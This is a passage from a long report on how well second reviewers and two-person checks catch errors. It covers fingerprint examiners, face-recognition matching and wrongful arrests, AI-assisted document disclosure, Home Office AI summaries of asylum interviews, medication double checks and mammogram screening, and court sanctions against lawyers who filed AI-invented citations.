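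The correction came from a different organisation with different records. Daoud's prints were not in the database that the FBI had searched, so another examiner working through the same 20 candidates could have rejected Mayfield but could not have found the right man. The FBI also ignored a warning on April 13. The Inspector General thought it should have asked for the reasons behind the Spanish result and given the prints to an examiner who had not yet reached a conclusion. Similarly, when an opponent challenges a citation, a law firm could ask a lawyer who has not already approved the brief to check it.

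### Tests with known answers

Ulery and colleagues gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 744 pairs. The same finger had made both prints in 520 pairs. The other 224 came from difficult comparisons produced by searches of the FBI's database. The examiners worked alone and did not see anyone else's answers.

The examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of about 0.1%. No two examiners made the same false match. Each pair of prints went to an average of 23 examiners, so if these six pairs were typical, other examiners compared them about 130 times without repeating the error. This is strong evidence that a blind second examiner would catch most false matches. It does not rule out that second examiners would repeat one or two in a hundred, and the Mayfield case shows that a rare print can mislead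 several experts.

Wrong exclusions were much more common. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the true matches they compared, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. Ulery and colleagues estimated that two examiners would both exclude the same true match about 0.85% of the time. This is higher than would be expected by chance, because some pairs were harder than others. A second examiner would still have caught most of these errors.

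The researchers calculated these benefits by combining the answers of people who worked separately. But in a laboratory, a verifier who receives only matches knows what the first examiner decided even if nobody tells her. Ulery and colleagues therefore recommend mixing in cases that the first examiner excluded or found inconclusive. The check of the deportation motion described earlier has the same weakness, because the second reviewer sees only citations the first approved. The firm could leave some rejected citations in her copy, as long as someone removes them before filing.

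The 2011 test results also cast doubt on how the FBI's verification worked in 2004. Examiners in the test often disagreed about whether a print was clear enough to support a conclusion. In 4.8% of decisions about prints from the same finger, an examiner did not declare a match even though most of the others who saw the pair did. Yet the FBI unit chief told the Inspector General that he had not had to settle any dispute between an examiner and a verifier since 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. There may have been no disputes because the first examiners knew someone would check their work and were careful.

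If the FBI's verifiers had worked independently, they would probably have declined some of those thousands of identifications, even if the prints were easier than those in the test. Some verifiers may have settled their doubts informally, but deference to the first examiner was probably part of the reason. A law firm would have similar grounds to suspect deference if its second reviewers never objected.

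In 2025, Hicklin and colleagues published a newer test that used candidates from the FBI's current search system, whose size could make it better at finding close look-alikes. The researchers assigned 100 pairs to each of 156 examiners and did not tell them that only 20 of the pairs were true matches. The examiners gave 14,224 responses in all (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*).

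About 0.2% of the responses to prints from different fingers were false matches. The total includes responses in which the examiner judged the print unusable, so this rate is not directly comparable with the 0.1% from 2011. One examiner made most of the false matches, and no other examiner repeated any of them. A second person is particularly useful here because the first reviewer may be unreliable without the firm knowing it.

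Examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of the true matches, and other examiners repeated 15% of those errors. If the errors had been independent, a second examiner would have repeated only about 4% of them. The earlier formula for correlated misses also works for wrong exclusions and gives a correlation of roughly 0.11, close to the 0.07 in Cymek's blind letter search. Both figures come from people who could not see each other's answers, so we can learn little from them about a verifier who knows that a colleague has declared a match.

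### Pairs and groups who match faces

People are much worse at matching unfamiliar faces. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, asked volunteers to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Each volunteer judged the same 80 pairs three times and rated their confidence each time. In one experiment, 113 people completed all three rounds in a single session, and in another, 83 people completed one round a week for three weeks. They then averaged the ratings of two or three people who had never communicated.

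| Who decided | Correct when photos showed one person, single session | Correct when photos showed two people, single session | Correct when photos showed one person, weekly sessions | Correct when photos showed two people, weekly sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, once | 85.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 77.3% |
| One person, three times | 92.2% | 75.8% | 87.8% | 79.9% |
| Two people | 89.9% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 81.5% |
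| Three people | 95.2% | 81.7% | 92.3% | 84.8% |

Adding a second person helped less with false matches, the errors that matter most to a suspect, than with other errors. In the single session, false matches fell only from 21.3% to 20.0% of the pairs that showed two different people, and in the weekly sessions from 22.7% to 18.5%. The volunteers became more inclined to answer "same" as the single session went on, which probably hid some of the benefit.

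Averaging also lets one confident "same" outweigh a hesitant "different", which a rule requiring both people to approve would prevent.

Real pairs who talk to each other may gain less than these calculated pairs. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) summarises earlier research in which working in pairs helped people match faces, but the better partner's ability limited how well the pair did.

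In one experiment, 376 volunteers rated whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Some were told that a person or a computer had already judged each pair. A verdict of "same person" or "different people" shifted the volunteers' ratings by a full step on a seven-point scale. The shift was about the same whether the verdict supposedly came from a person or a computer, although volunteers said they trusted people less.

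The labels did not make the volunteers worse at telling similar and different faces apart. Howard and colleagues concluded that people still paid attention but accepted a match on less resemblance after reading "same person". Logging how long a reviewer spent on each match would therefore not reveal this bias.

People who answer before they see the software's suggestion can still be misled by it if they can change their answers afterwards. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The verdicts improved their overall accuracy, especially when they had only two seconds to look, but made them less accurate on the pairs the system got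 wrong. On average, they remained less accurate than the system alone.

An organisation could get more from such a procedure by keeping reviewers' first answers. If a reviewer initially rejects a match the software proposed, a third person could examine it, even if she later changes her mind. The reviewers' skill also matters. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports a related set of experiments in which the average person with software help again did worse than the software alone, but a relatively skilled group did better with the software than either the group or the software did alone.

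Police searches are harder than these tests because the software returns several people who all resemble the suspect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 volunteers a surveillance image from a real investigation and three candidates, all look-alikes whom the researchers had found online and presumed innocent. Volunteers could answer "none of them", but 110 picked one of the three.

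The researchers had assigned each candidate a confidence score at random. Volunteers thought candidates with higher scores looked more like the suspect, but were no more likely to pick them. Hiding the software's score may therefore prevent fewer false matches than one might expect. In another task, the researchers randomly attached background details to the candidates, and volunteers most often picked the one who had supposedly committed similar crimes. A second examiner should therefore compare the faces before reading the case file.

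Most of these participants were members of the public, and trained examiners may do better. But Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which professional facial examiners were wrong about 30% of the time on simulated searches that used better images than police often have.

### Wrongful arrests and police policies

Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has identified at least 15 people whom US police have arrested since 2019 after false face matches. This count cannot be used to calculate an error rate because it leaves out correct matches, false matches that an examiner rejected, and mistakes that never became public.

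One of the 15 is Jalil Richardson, whom software flagged as an 85% match for a man who had sold a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and his time cards showed he was at work when the car was sold. He spent 86 days in jail. The sheriff's office denied that the software was the deciding factor, but the only other investigative step Reason could identify was showing a photo line-up to a witness and the witness's brother.

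Two people shown the same line-up may not provide an independent two-person check, because they are likely to make correlated mistakes. The ACLU explained the problem in a lawsuit for another man, Robert Dillon. Face recognition picks someone because he resembles the culprit, whereas police choose the others in the line-up because they resemble the person it picked. An innocent candidate may therefore look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, and a witness who picks him may only be repeating the software's mistake.

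Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a later arrest that two examiners would not have prevented, even if neither made a mistake. A sex offender had taken photographs from another man's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer through a dating app. Police ran the photographs through a face-recognition database and arrested the man they showed, a supermarket assistant manager with no connection to the offence. The match was correct, so a second examiner should have confirmed it. To catch the error, police needed to investigate who controlled the dating account.

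Some police policies call for this kind of outside evidence. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, which runs the database, says its results are never "matches" and require independent investigation. According to a complaint described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), police policy in Florence, Kentucky, allows face recognition to be used for leads but not to establish identity by itself. A detective there allegedly relied on a match alone to have Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

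In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, ruling that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". A second examiner's agreement would be weak corroboration, because it rests on the same two images. The second check is still useful before an investigation begins, since it can keep an innocent person from becoming a suspect. But police also need evidence that does not depend on the face.

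A written or spoken policy does not show what officers do. In 2025, Jacksonville's sheriff said that if anyone offered a face-recognition hit as sufficient grounds for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. The same office later arrested Richardson. To judge whether a second-examiner rule works, a police force would need to record how often second examiners reject a match that the first approved, and how often later evidence proves them right.

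### Applying the fingerprint routine to legal documents

The fingerprint results apply best to narrow questions with a definite answer, such as whether a quotation appears in an opinion. Two lawyers who check this separately are unlikely to make the same mistake if both search the full text.

The results are harder to apply to whether a case supports an argument, because that question may have no single right answer. A fingerprint has one true source, yet examiners in the 2011 test were unanimous on only 48% of the pairs from the same finger and 33% of the pairs from different fingers, counting only prints they judged clear enough to identify someone. Lawyers judging a case may disagree more often than the examiners did.

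Lawyers also cannot avoid context as easily as fingerprint examiners can. An examiner does not need to know whether the suspect has a criminal record, but a lawyer has to know what the client is arguing to decide whether a case helps. She could write down what the court decided on the cited page before reading the brief, but that would keep only the first part of her check free from the brief's influence.

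Letting reviewers say that they cannot tell would also help. The Inspector General found that the FBI laboratory's narrow criteria for an "inconclusive" result could put pressure on examiners to declare a match, especially after a terrible crime, and recommended making that answer more widely available. A lawyer who can only tick "approve" or "reject" faces similar pressure. If she can mark a citation as uncertain, the firm can ask a specialist to read the case or can narrow the claim that the citation supports.

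## Second review measured in document disclosure, asylum decisions and medicine

Document disclosure, called discovery in the United States, provides some of the best measurements of how often lawyers disagree about the same material. Each side in a lawsuit must hand over its relevant documents, except privileged ones such as confidential legal advice. In a large case, software ranks or labels the documents, junior lawyers decide which are relevant, and senior lawyers re-review some of those decisions. Many lawyers still read documents one by one for privilege because software has been less effective at finding privileged documents than relevant ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026).

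Lawyers judge a disclosure review by its recall (the share of relevant documents it found) and its precision (the share of documents it marked relevant that were relevant). A review that marks every document relevant has perfect recall but low precision.

### How often two reviewers agree

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents both reviewers marked relevant divided by the number at least one of them did. In the earlier studies they cite, overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. The lowest figures come from a 2010 study in which two new teams re-reviewed documents from a US merger investigation. Of every 100 documents that either the original reviewers or a new team marked relevant, both marked only about 16. One expert, a state archivist,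 was also inconsistent with himself when he coded the same documents at two different times, with an overlap of 0.602–0.806.

Overlap ignores the documents that both reviewers reject, which are usually the great majority. In a 2026 study by the US law firm Redgrave, the overlap between an expert and a team of contract lawyers was 0.322, but the published figures imply that they gave the same answer on about 90% of the 1,000 sampled documents. A high rate of agreement can therefore hide disagreement about most of the documents that at least one reviewer accepted.

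### What a second approval changed

The Redgrave study compared two ways of reviewing 45,004 documents from the archive of the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. Keeling describes the documents as deliberately difficult in *Results Are In*. In one review, a single lawyer spent 18 hours directing aiR, a generative AI tool. In the other, 24 people spent 1,123 hours coding documents that older machine-learning software had selected. An expert coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and marked 73 as relevant. Measured against the expert's coding, the AI found 88% of the relevant documents and the human team found 64%, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*.

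Cormack and Grossman object that the two reviews followed different rules. The human team handed over a document only if the software put it forward and a contract lawyer also marked it relevant, whereas the AI's output needed no lawyer's approval. They recalculated recall for both tools under each rule:

| Tool | Recall if the tool decides alone | Recall if a contract lawyer must also approve |
|---|---|---|
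| Generative AI (aiR) | 88% | 59.5% |
| Older machine-learning software | 97.2% | 64% |

Requiring a lawyer's approval lowered recall by roughly 30 percentage points with either tool. The older software's output still needed narrowing because it had selected more than three-quarters of the collection, but the lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered relevant. Cormack and Grossman caution that the expert's judgment is not infallible, so some of those rejections may reflect a different but reasonable view of relevance.

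In disclosure, unlike in a brief, a wrong rejection can be more serious than a wrong acceptance, because it may keep evidence from the other side. So a second reviewer should also read some of the documents that the first reviewer rejected.

When the expert looked again at 151 close calls he had marked not relevant, this time seeing the AI's reasoning, he changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron points out that no second expert judged whether the AI's reasoning had corrected him or merely persuaded him. Nor did anyone test whether it could lead him to reject documents he had marked relevant. Because the AI's reasoning had primed the expert, a blind review of the same documents by another expert would have made the exercise far more informative.

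### When a quality-control sample misleads

Reviewers often estimate recall by checking a random sample of the documents they have set aside as irrelevant. Suppose they find 900 relevant documents and set aside 10,000 others. If a sample of 500 of those contains five relevant documents, or 1%, the full 10,000 probably contain about 100. The reviewers would therefore have found 900 of about 1,000 relevant documents, a recall of about 90%.

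In the Redgrave study, the human team estimated from a sample that it had found 100% of the relevant documents, but the true figure was 64%. Cameron explains that the standard check could not detect relevant documents that the reviewers themselves had wrongly rejected. Cormack and Grossman's figures fit this explanation. The software had put forward nearly all the relevant documents, and a lawyer had read and rejected most of those that were lost. A useful sample has to include documents that reviewers rejected as well as those the software set aside.

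The same caution applies to vendors' figures. A press release on Business Wire gives an average estimated recall of 97.8% for ten reviews with the AI tool Syllo, but the reliability of that estimate depends on the sample behind it. Opposing parties may be unable to test such figures in court. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a US ruling that let a defendant use aiR without disclosing its error rate, its estimate of the relevant documents left behind or the number of people validating the results.

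Research outside law has a similar limitation. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared how well people and language models chose studies for a research review. Two human workflows and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found 82–83% of 316 eligible records. But the researchers could confirm eligibility only for records that had been read in full in the original review, so a record that the original screening wrongly excluded does not count as a miss for either the people or the models.

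### Second checks of asylum and benefits decisions

The EU's asylum agency lists the four-eyes principle in its guide to quality assurance (EUAA, 2026). In the UK Home Office's "Second Pair of Eyes" check, a specially trained decision-maker reviews certain asylum decisions, such as those involving medical evidence. According to the Asylum Information Database's *Number of staff and nature of the first instance authority*, the Home Office stopped these checks in April 2023 for claims that it certifies as bound to fail. There are no public figures on how many decisions the second reviewer overturns.

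The US Social Security Administration (SSA) publishes much more about its second reviews. In the 2024 financial year, its reviewers re-examined 265,611 decisions to grant disability benefits, just over half of the grants in the programme. They returned 4.4% as deficient, and SSA expected 1.8% to become refusals. Some applicants win their benefits back on appeal. For 2016, SSA estimated that 1.2% of reviewed cases would remain refusals after all appeals.

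These reviewers knew that a colleague had approved each claim, so deference may have kept the rates low. The figures also cover only grants, so they leave out applicants whom the first official wrongly refused. A German re-check similarly focused on grants. By 2018, officials had reviewed 3,562 asylum decisions from offices with unusual grant rates and sent 147 (4.1%) on for possible revocation, according to a note by the Left party's parliamentary group, Linksfraktion.

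Checks of British asylum decisions have found many more faults. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) covers 3,040 routine checks in the year to October 2025. Assessors rated 54% of the decisions satisfactory, 40% unsatisfactory but with the right outcome, and 6% wrong. When senior caseworkers checked the work of the technical specialists responsible for quality, they rated only 38% satisfactory, and some offices did not do these checks. A central team separately examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and concluded that 37 lacked sufficient evidence.

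The error rate depends on which cases the reviewers choose and what standard they apply. Even the basic count is uncertain, because the Home Office calculated that 62% of decisions were satisfactory, while ICIBI's inspectors calculated 54% for the same period. ICIBI's *An inspection of administrative reviews* warns that overturn rates are evidence about the original decisions only if the reviews are good.

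### The Home Office's AI summaries

In 2024, the Home Office tested an AI tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week phases in two offices. In the first, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 did not; in the second, 45 did and 15 did not. The decision-makers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Technical specialists read every summary beforehand and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Decision-makers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average.

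The Home Office re-checked a sample of the decisions. The proportion that passed was similar in both groups, and assessors did not attribute any of the failures to the tool. But the evaluation does not give the sample size or the pass rates. Even if assessors had examined all 429 logged cases, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 16 percentage points or more, assuming roughly half the decisions would pass. Because the specialists had already removed the summaries they found faulty, the pilot also could not show whether a decision-maker would have noticed a bad one.

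The time saving is also hard to interpret. In *Asylum*, a minister's answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) says that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a case. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) argues that the tool can save reading time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. But a summary could also help people read the full transcript faster by showing them what to expect. That would still prime them, and they might miss a fact that the summary left out.

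The Home Office gave the tool to all its asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Illingworth reports from freedom of information replies that specialists have since checked 203 summaries and failed 45 (22%). This is more than double the rate in the pilot, although the marking standards may differ. Summaries that fail or raise concerns go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed again, so the second reviewers evidently did not just copy the first verdict. But the published results include no second review of the 139 summaries that passed, where any errors the first reviewers missed would be.

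The marking scheme could also hide omissions, because specialists score whether a summary includes the most important facts, but a low score for this cannot fail a summary by itself. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the tool suspended, puts the share of summaries checked at 0.3% and says the government has no plans for an independent audit.

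### Medication checks and mammograms

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient. In 2020, a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer medication errors than single checking. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (2025) overstates this finding when it describes the review as showing that double checking is ineffective. As *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* explains, most of the underlying studies did not define independent checking or did not measure whether nurses did it. Those studies therefore could not distinguish an ineffective procedure from an effective one that nurses rarely followed.

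Later research suggests that nurses rarely follow it. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article by a safety consultancy, summarises a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues, who watched nurses give drugs to children in hospital. The nurses did more than 90% of the required double checks, but only 1% of the checks were independent. Required double checks had no significant association with errors. When nurses double checked a drug that didn't require it, errors were slightly less common, perhaps because something had made the nurses suspicious. The consultancy used AI to help write the article, and an earlier version cited a study that the AI had invented, which a reader discovered when she could not find the paper.

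*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) lists common obstacles, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. Even in a simulation, participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025) completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check.

Trials of breast cancer screening have stronger designs. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång and colleagues, 2023) reports early results from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read each mammogram with the highest score, and one radiologist read each of the others. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under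 standard double reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44%.

The trial also followed the women to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and include some that the readers missed. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Two people still read the riskiest images, so the trial does not show that a second reader is useless. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the effect of using it to assign readers is hard to separate from the effect of those marks.

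### Why the results differ

Some of the variation comes from how clear the right answer is. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a nurse can compare a dose with the prescription, but two lawyers may reasonably disagree about whether a document is relevant, so a second reviewer who disagrees with the first may have found an error or may just have a different view.

The benefit of a second check also depends on how common errors are. An older hospital study, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. That is a 29% reduction, but it takes about 1,160 double checks to prevent one error. If a law firm's first reviewers let through 13 wrong citations per 1,000, the same proportional reduction would prevent one for roughly every 270 citations that a second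 reviewer checked.

Second checks are often independent in name only, as in Westbrook's study, so research on required double checks may be measuring the effect of a second signature rather than of an independent review.

Routine records are not enough to measure how much a second reviewer helps, because they include the errors she caught but not those both reviewers missed. They also don't show how careful the first reviewer would have been without her, and people in Cymek's experiments checked less when they had a partner. If a firm's second reviewers reject 4% of citations, some of those rejections may be for errors that the first reviewers would have caught if they had been working alone.

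Comparing offices with different rules can be just as misleading, because the offices may differ in other ways. *Medical error in neonatal units* (2026) surveyed 89 Italian units for newborn babies. Among units that double-checked the preparation of every drug, 27% reported five or more medication errors a year, compared with 38% of those that double-checked none and 69% of those that double-checked only high-risk drugs. Checking only the riskiest drugs is unlikely to cause more errors than checking none. The units with targeted checks may have introduced them because errors were frequent, or they may be better at noticing and reporting mistakes.

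Randomly assigning similar documents to one reviewer or two, as in the proposed law-firm trial with planted errors, would avoid this problem.

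## Court cases in which AI errors passed several lawyers

Nobody appears to have run such a trial with lawyers. The most detailed accounts of AI errors getting past several lawyers are court sanctions orders and the letters firms write to judges afterwards. The cases fall into four groups: several lawyers signed but nobody checked, each person thought the other had checked, a review missed the errors, or the errors entered after the research was finished. In most of the cases, no second person is known to have opened the cited sources, so they are better evidence of how a firm ends up without a second check than of how well a careful check works.

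### Several lawyers signed and nobody checked

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas set out what each of five lawyers did before filing two faulty briefs. Lexos was suing Overstock over patents on changing a website's cursor image. In June 2025, Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had used an incomplete definition of a key term. Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with over 30 years' experience who practised with one paralegal, drafted the response. He asked ChatGPT twice for supporting case law and checked none of the results. The second time, he told it to act as a judge and write an order in Lexos's favour.

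Judge Julie Robinson listed 11 problems in the brief. One case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist, and its docket number belonged to a social security appeal that Robinson had handled. In most of the other citations, the brief attributed invented quotations to real cases or cited them for points they did not support, and one of those cases supported the opposite conclusion.

All five lawyers signed both briefs, and Robinson publicly admonished all five. She then set further sanctions according to each lawyer's part in the failure:

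| Role | Work on the briefs before filing | Further sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Co-counsel who drafted the response | Used ChatGPT and did not verify the results | $5,000 fine, loss of permission to appear in the case, a report to his state disciplinary authorities, and a filed account of new checking procedures |
| Lead lawyer, who managed his firm | Looked at neither brief | $3,000 fine and a filed account of new checking procedures |
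| Senior counsel at the same firm | Read neither brief | $3,000 fine |
| Local counsel | Read both in full but checked no citations | $1,000 fine |
| Associate | Drafted other sections of one brief, and added exhibit numbers and fixed typing errors in the other | None |

The local counsel, David Cooper, came closest to being a second reviewer. Lawyers from another state usually need a member of the local bar to appear with them, and in Kansas that person must also sign and file their documents. Cooper received the drafts on July 7, 2025, the day they were due. He read them and followed the arguments, but none of the quotations or citations "drew [his] attention", so he did not look any of them up.

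Earlier in the same case, Cooper had noticed an incomplete citation in a draft, found the original case and corrected the citation before filing. As a second reviewer, he caught this error only because the citation looked wrong. Looking for visible flaws works for typing errors and gaps but works badly for AI errors, because an invented citation usually looks complete. The *Hockett* citation, for example, had a docket number, a database number, a page and a date.

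Looking up a single citation at random would probably have made Cooper suspicious. The faulty brief cited 11 authorities that Robinson found false or misused, and only three case citations were left after she removed the bad ones.

The associate, Michael Doell, had less freedom to act. His superiors had not asked him to review the substance of Seth's draft, and Robinson recognised the "difficult power differential" between him and a co-counsel with three decades of experience. She still found that he had broken the rule, because a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the errors. A firm that wants an associate to be a second reviewer has to assign that job explicitly and allow the associate to reject a senior lawyer's citations.

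The lead lawyer's firm banned AI, as Judge Neals's chambers did, but the ban did not cover Seth, who worked elsewhere. Robinson ordered the lead lawyer to introduce specific procedures for verifying authorities, because a ban without training, enforcement or checking could fail again in the same way.

Seth's circumstances are a good argument for a real second check. His mother and aunt were both in hospital when he wrote the brief, and both died that summer. He had no previous ethical lapses and did not tell his colleagues he was struggling. A firm cannot always know when a normally reliable lawyer is under strain, but a colleague who opened the sources would have protected the client anyway.

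Nonexistent cases also appeared in both sides' briefs in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi contract dispute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026) reproduces part of Judge Sharion Aycock's order. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer drafted the briefs, which carried a local lawyer's signature. One local lawyer had discussed the substance of the drafts with the drafter but had not reviewed the legal citations. The other did not know that the motions were being filed, though he had earlier given permission to use his signature.

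The first of these lawyers shows why a conversation is a poor substitute for a check. Two lawyers can sensibly discuss an argument without either noticing that the cases behind it are invented. This lawyer was evidently able to check her client's filings, since she went through all of them thoroughly, but she did so only after the judge demanded an explanation.

### How courts treat local counsel

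Local counsel fared better in a Delaware case in November 2026 than in *Lexos*. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules over authorities that AI had invented, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

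Cooper's position was almost the same. He too received the drafts late and accepted that he should have checked them, and he had already decided not to serve as local counsel for 12 months. Robinson fined him $1,000. Both judges found a violation and treated local counsel more leniently than the others they fined, so the two outcomes are closer than they look. Robinson said she gave heavy weight to Cooper's acceptance of his duty, an acceptance that the two lawyers who had read nothing did not share.

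Other courts have been much harsher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026) describes an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which a magistrate judge ordered local counsel to pay $14,205.66. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Sanctioned Over AI Use on Both Sides in Federal Case* (2026) reports that the penalties for the four lawyers in *Withers* included fines, removal from the case and two-year bans on new appearances in that court. A local lawyer who signs without checking therefore cannot predict whether the penalty will be a reprimand or something much more serious.

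Late delivery is a fair reason to be lenient with an individual lawyer, but it also makes a second check almost impossible. In the deportation example, each reviewer needed three hours to read 30 authorities. If courts routinely excuse local counsel who receive a brief at the last minute, drafters have less reason to send it earlier. A fine gives local counsel a reason to insist on receiving briefs earlier. Refusing to sign is harder for them than for other lawyers, because the client may then miss the court's deadline. Cooper's firm has said it is developing a policy to require its lawyers to check every citation themselves when they act as local counsel.

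### Each person thought the other had checked

In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, which a California appeal court decided in July 2026, a lawyer and his paralegal each believed the other had verified the same quotations. The paralegal had verified every source in an earlier draft of the brief. The lawyer, Floyd, then used AI to add material during breaks in another trial. He said he asked the paralegal to verify the additions, but she said that after "a brief exchange" she thought he had already done so. The brief went to the court with fictitious quotations on important points. *Reason* reproduces much of the opinion.

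A misunderstanding seems to have caused the error. Although it looks like social loafing, there is no sign that either of them made less effort because the other was there. A review log would probably have prevented the error, because whoever filed the brief could have seen that nobody had signed for the new quotations.

The court held that the plan would have been inadequate even if both people had followed it. Floyd had never intended to read the cases himself or to ask another lawyer to do so, and under the state bar's guidance, a lawyer must review AI output before it goes to a court. Under this reasoning, a paralegal can add a useful second check but cannot replace the lawyer's review. The court ordered Floyd to pay $1,500.

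The judges also identified a clue that Floyd had missed. The quotations stated exactly the proposition he wanted, and one supposedly came from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier, yet he had not found them when he researched the same question for the trial court. That gave him a reason to be suspicious before he opened any sources. A second reviewer from outside the case would have had to open them, because she would not have known about his earlier research. This is another advantage of pairing an insider with an outsider.

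In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware business case, a lawyer also relied on a paralegal. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) reports that a senior partner signed a brief in January 2026 that contained fabricated quotations and inaccurate citations. The other side pointed them out five days later. The partner told the court that an oversight in a paralegal's citation check had let the errors through, and he submitted a corrected brief.

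The correction was also faulty. It removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. When the other side objected again, the partner insisted that the authorities supported his argument. Judge Wingate's replacement order had a similar weakness. Someone who has just corrected a citation may think the problem is solved, so a different person should check the correction.

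The judge fined the partner $2,500 for failing to verify the brief but did not penalise his firm, Richards Layton & Finger (Krebs, 2026, *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*). Legal 500 credits the firm's clear AI policy for sparing it. In *Lexos*, the court fined lawyers whose firm had banned AI entirely. Both courts penalised people who had signed, so a good policy may protect the firm, but the signer still has to check.

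### A review took place and missed the errors

Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion of April 2026 is the most troubling of these cases for supporters of two-person checks, because the firm's separate citation review failed to catch the AI errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* reproduces the apology from Andrew Dietderich, the partner who leads the firm's restructuring practice. He told the court that the review had also missed other errors, which seemed to be wholly or partly manual.

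The review missed both human and AI errors, so the review itself was probably weak. If it had missed only the AI errors, the most likely explanation would be that AI errors are unusually persuasive. Dietderich did not say how many people took part, whether they opened the sources or how much time they had. Invented cases are the easiest AI errors to catch, so at least some of the reviewers probably did not look up the citations they were supposed to check.

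The firm then re-reviewed all its filings in the matter. It found no further AI errors, but it did find clerical errors and a citation that confused a section of the US Bankruptcy Code with a procedural rule. This is evidence that another review can find errors the normal process missed. But it probably overstates how well a routine second check would work, because the reviewers knew the firm had just embarrassed itself in front of a judge and were probably more careful than usual.

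Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm that found the errors, had its own problem with AI errors in 2025. The legal journalist David Lat, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, adds that the firm later failed to catch AI errors in a co-counsel's filing in a different case. Different lawyers probably reviewed the opponent's and the co-counsel's filings, and two incidents prove little. But lawyers look for weaknesses when they read an opponent's brief, whereas they often read a co-counsel's brief because it has to be filed that day. A firm could bring some of that scrutiny to its own side's filings by asking the second reviewer to write down the best objection to each important citation.

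### Errors that entered after the research

According to The Daily Record, US District Judge Stephanie Gallagher ordered two Maryland partners at the firm Quinn Patton in 2026 to explain "rampant citation issues" in several briefs, which contained inaccurate quotations. The partners said that editing with what they described as a closed AI system had spoiled their Westlaw research.

"Closed" here is usually a promise that outsiders cannot see what the lawyers enter, and it does not cover accuracy. The problem affected several briefs, which suggests that nobody was comparing the edited text with the opinions.

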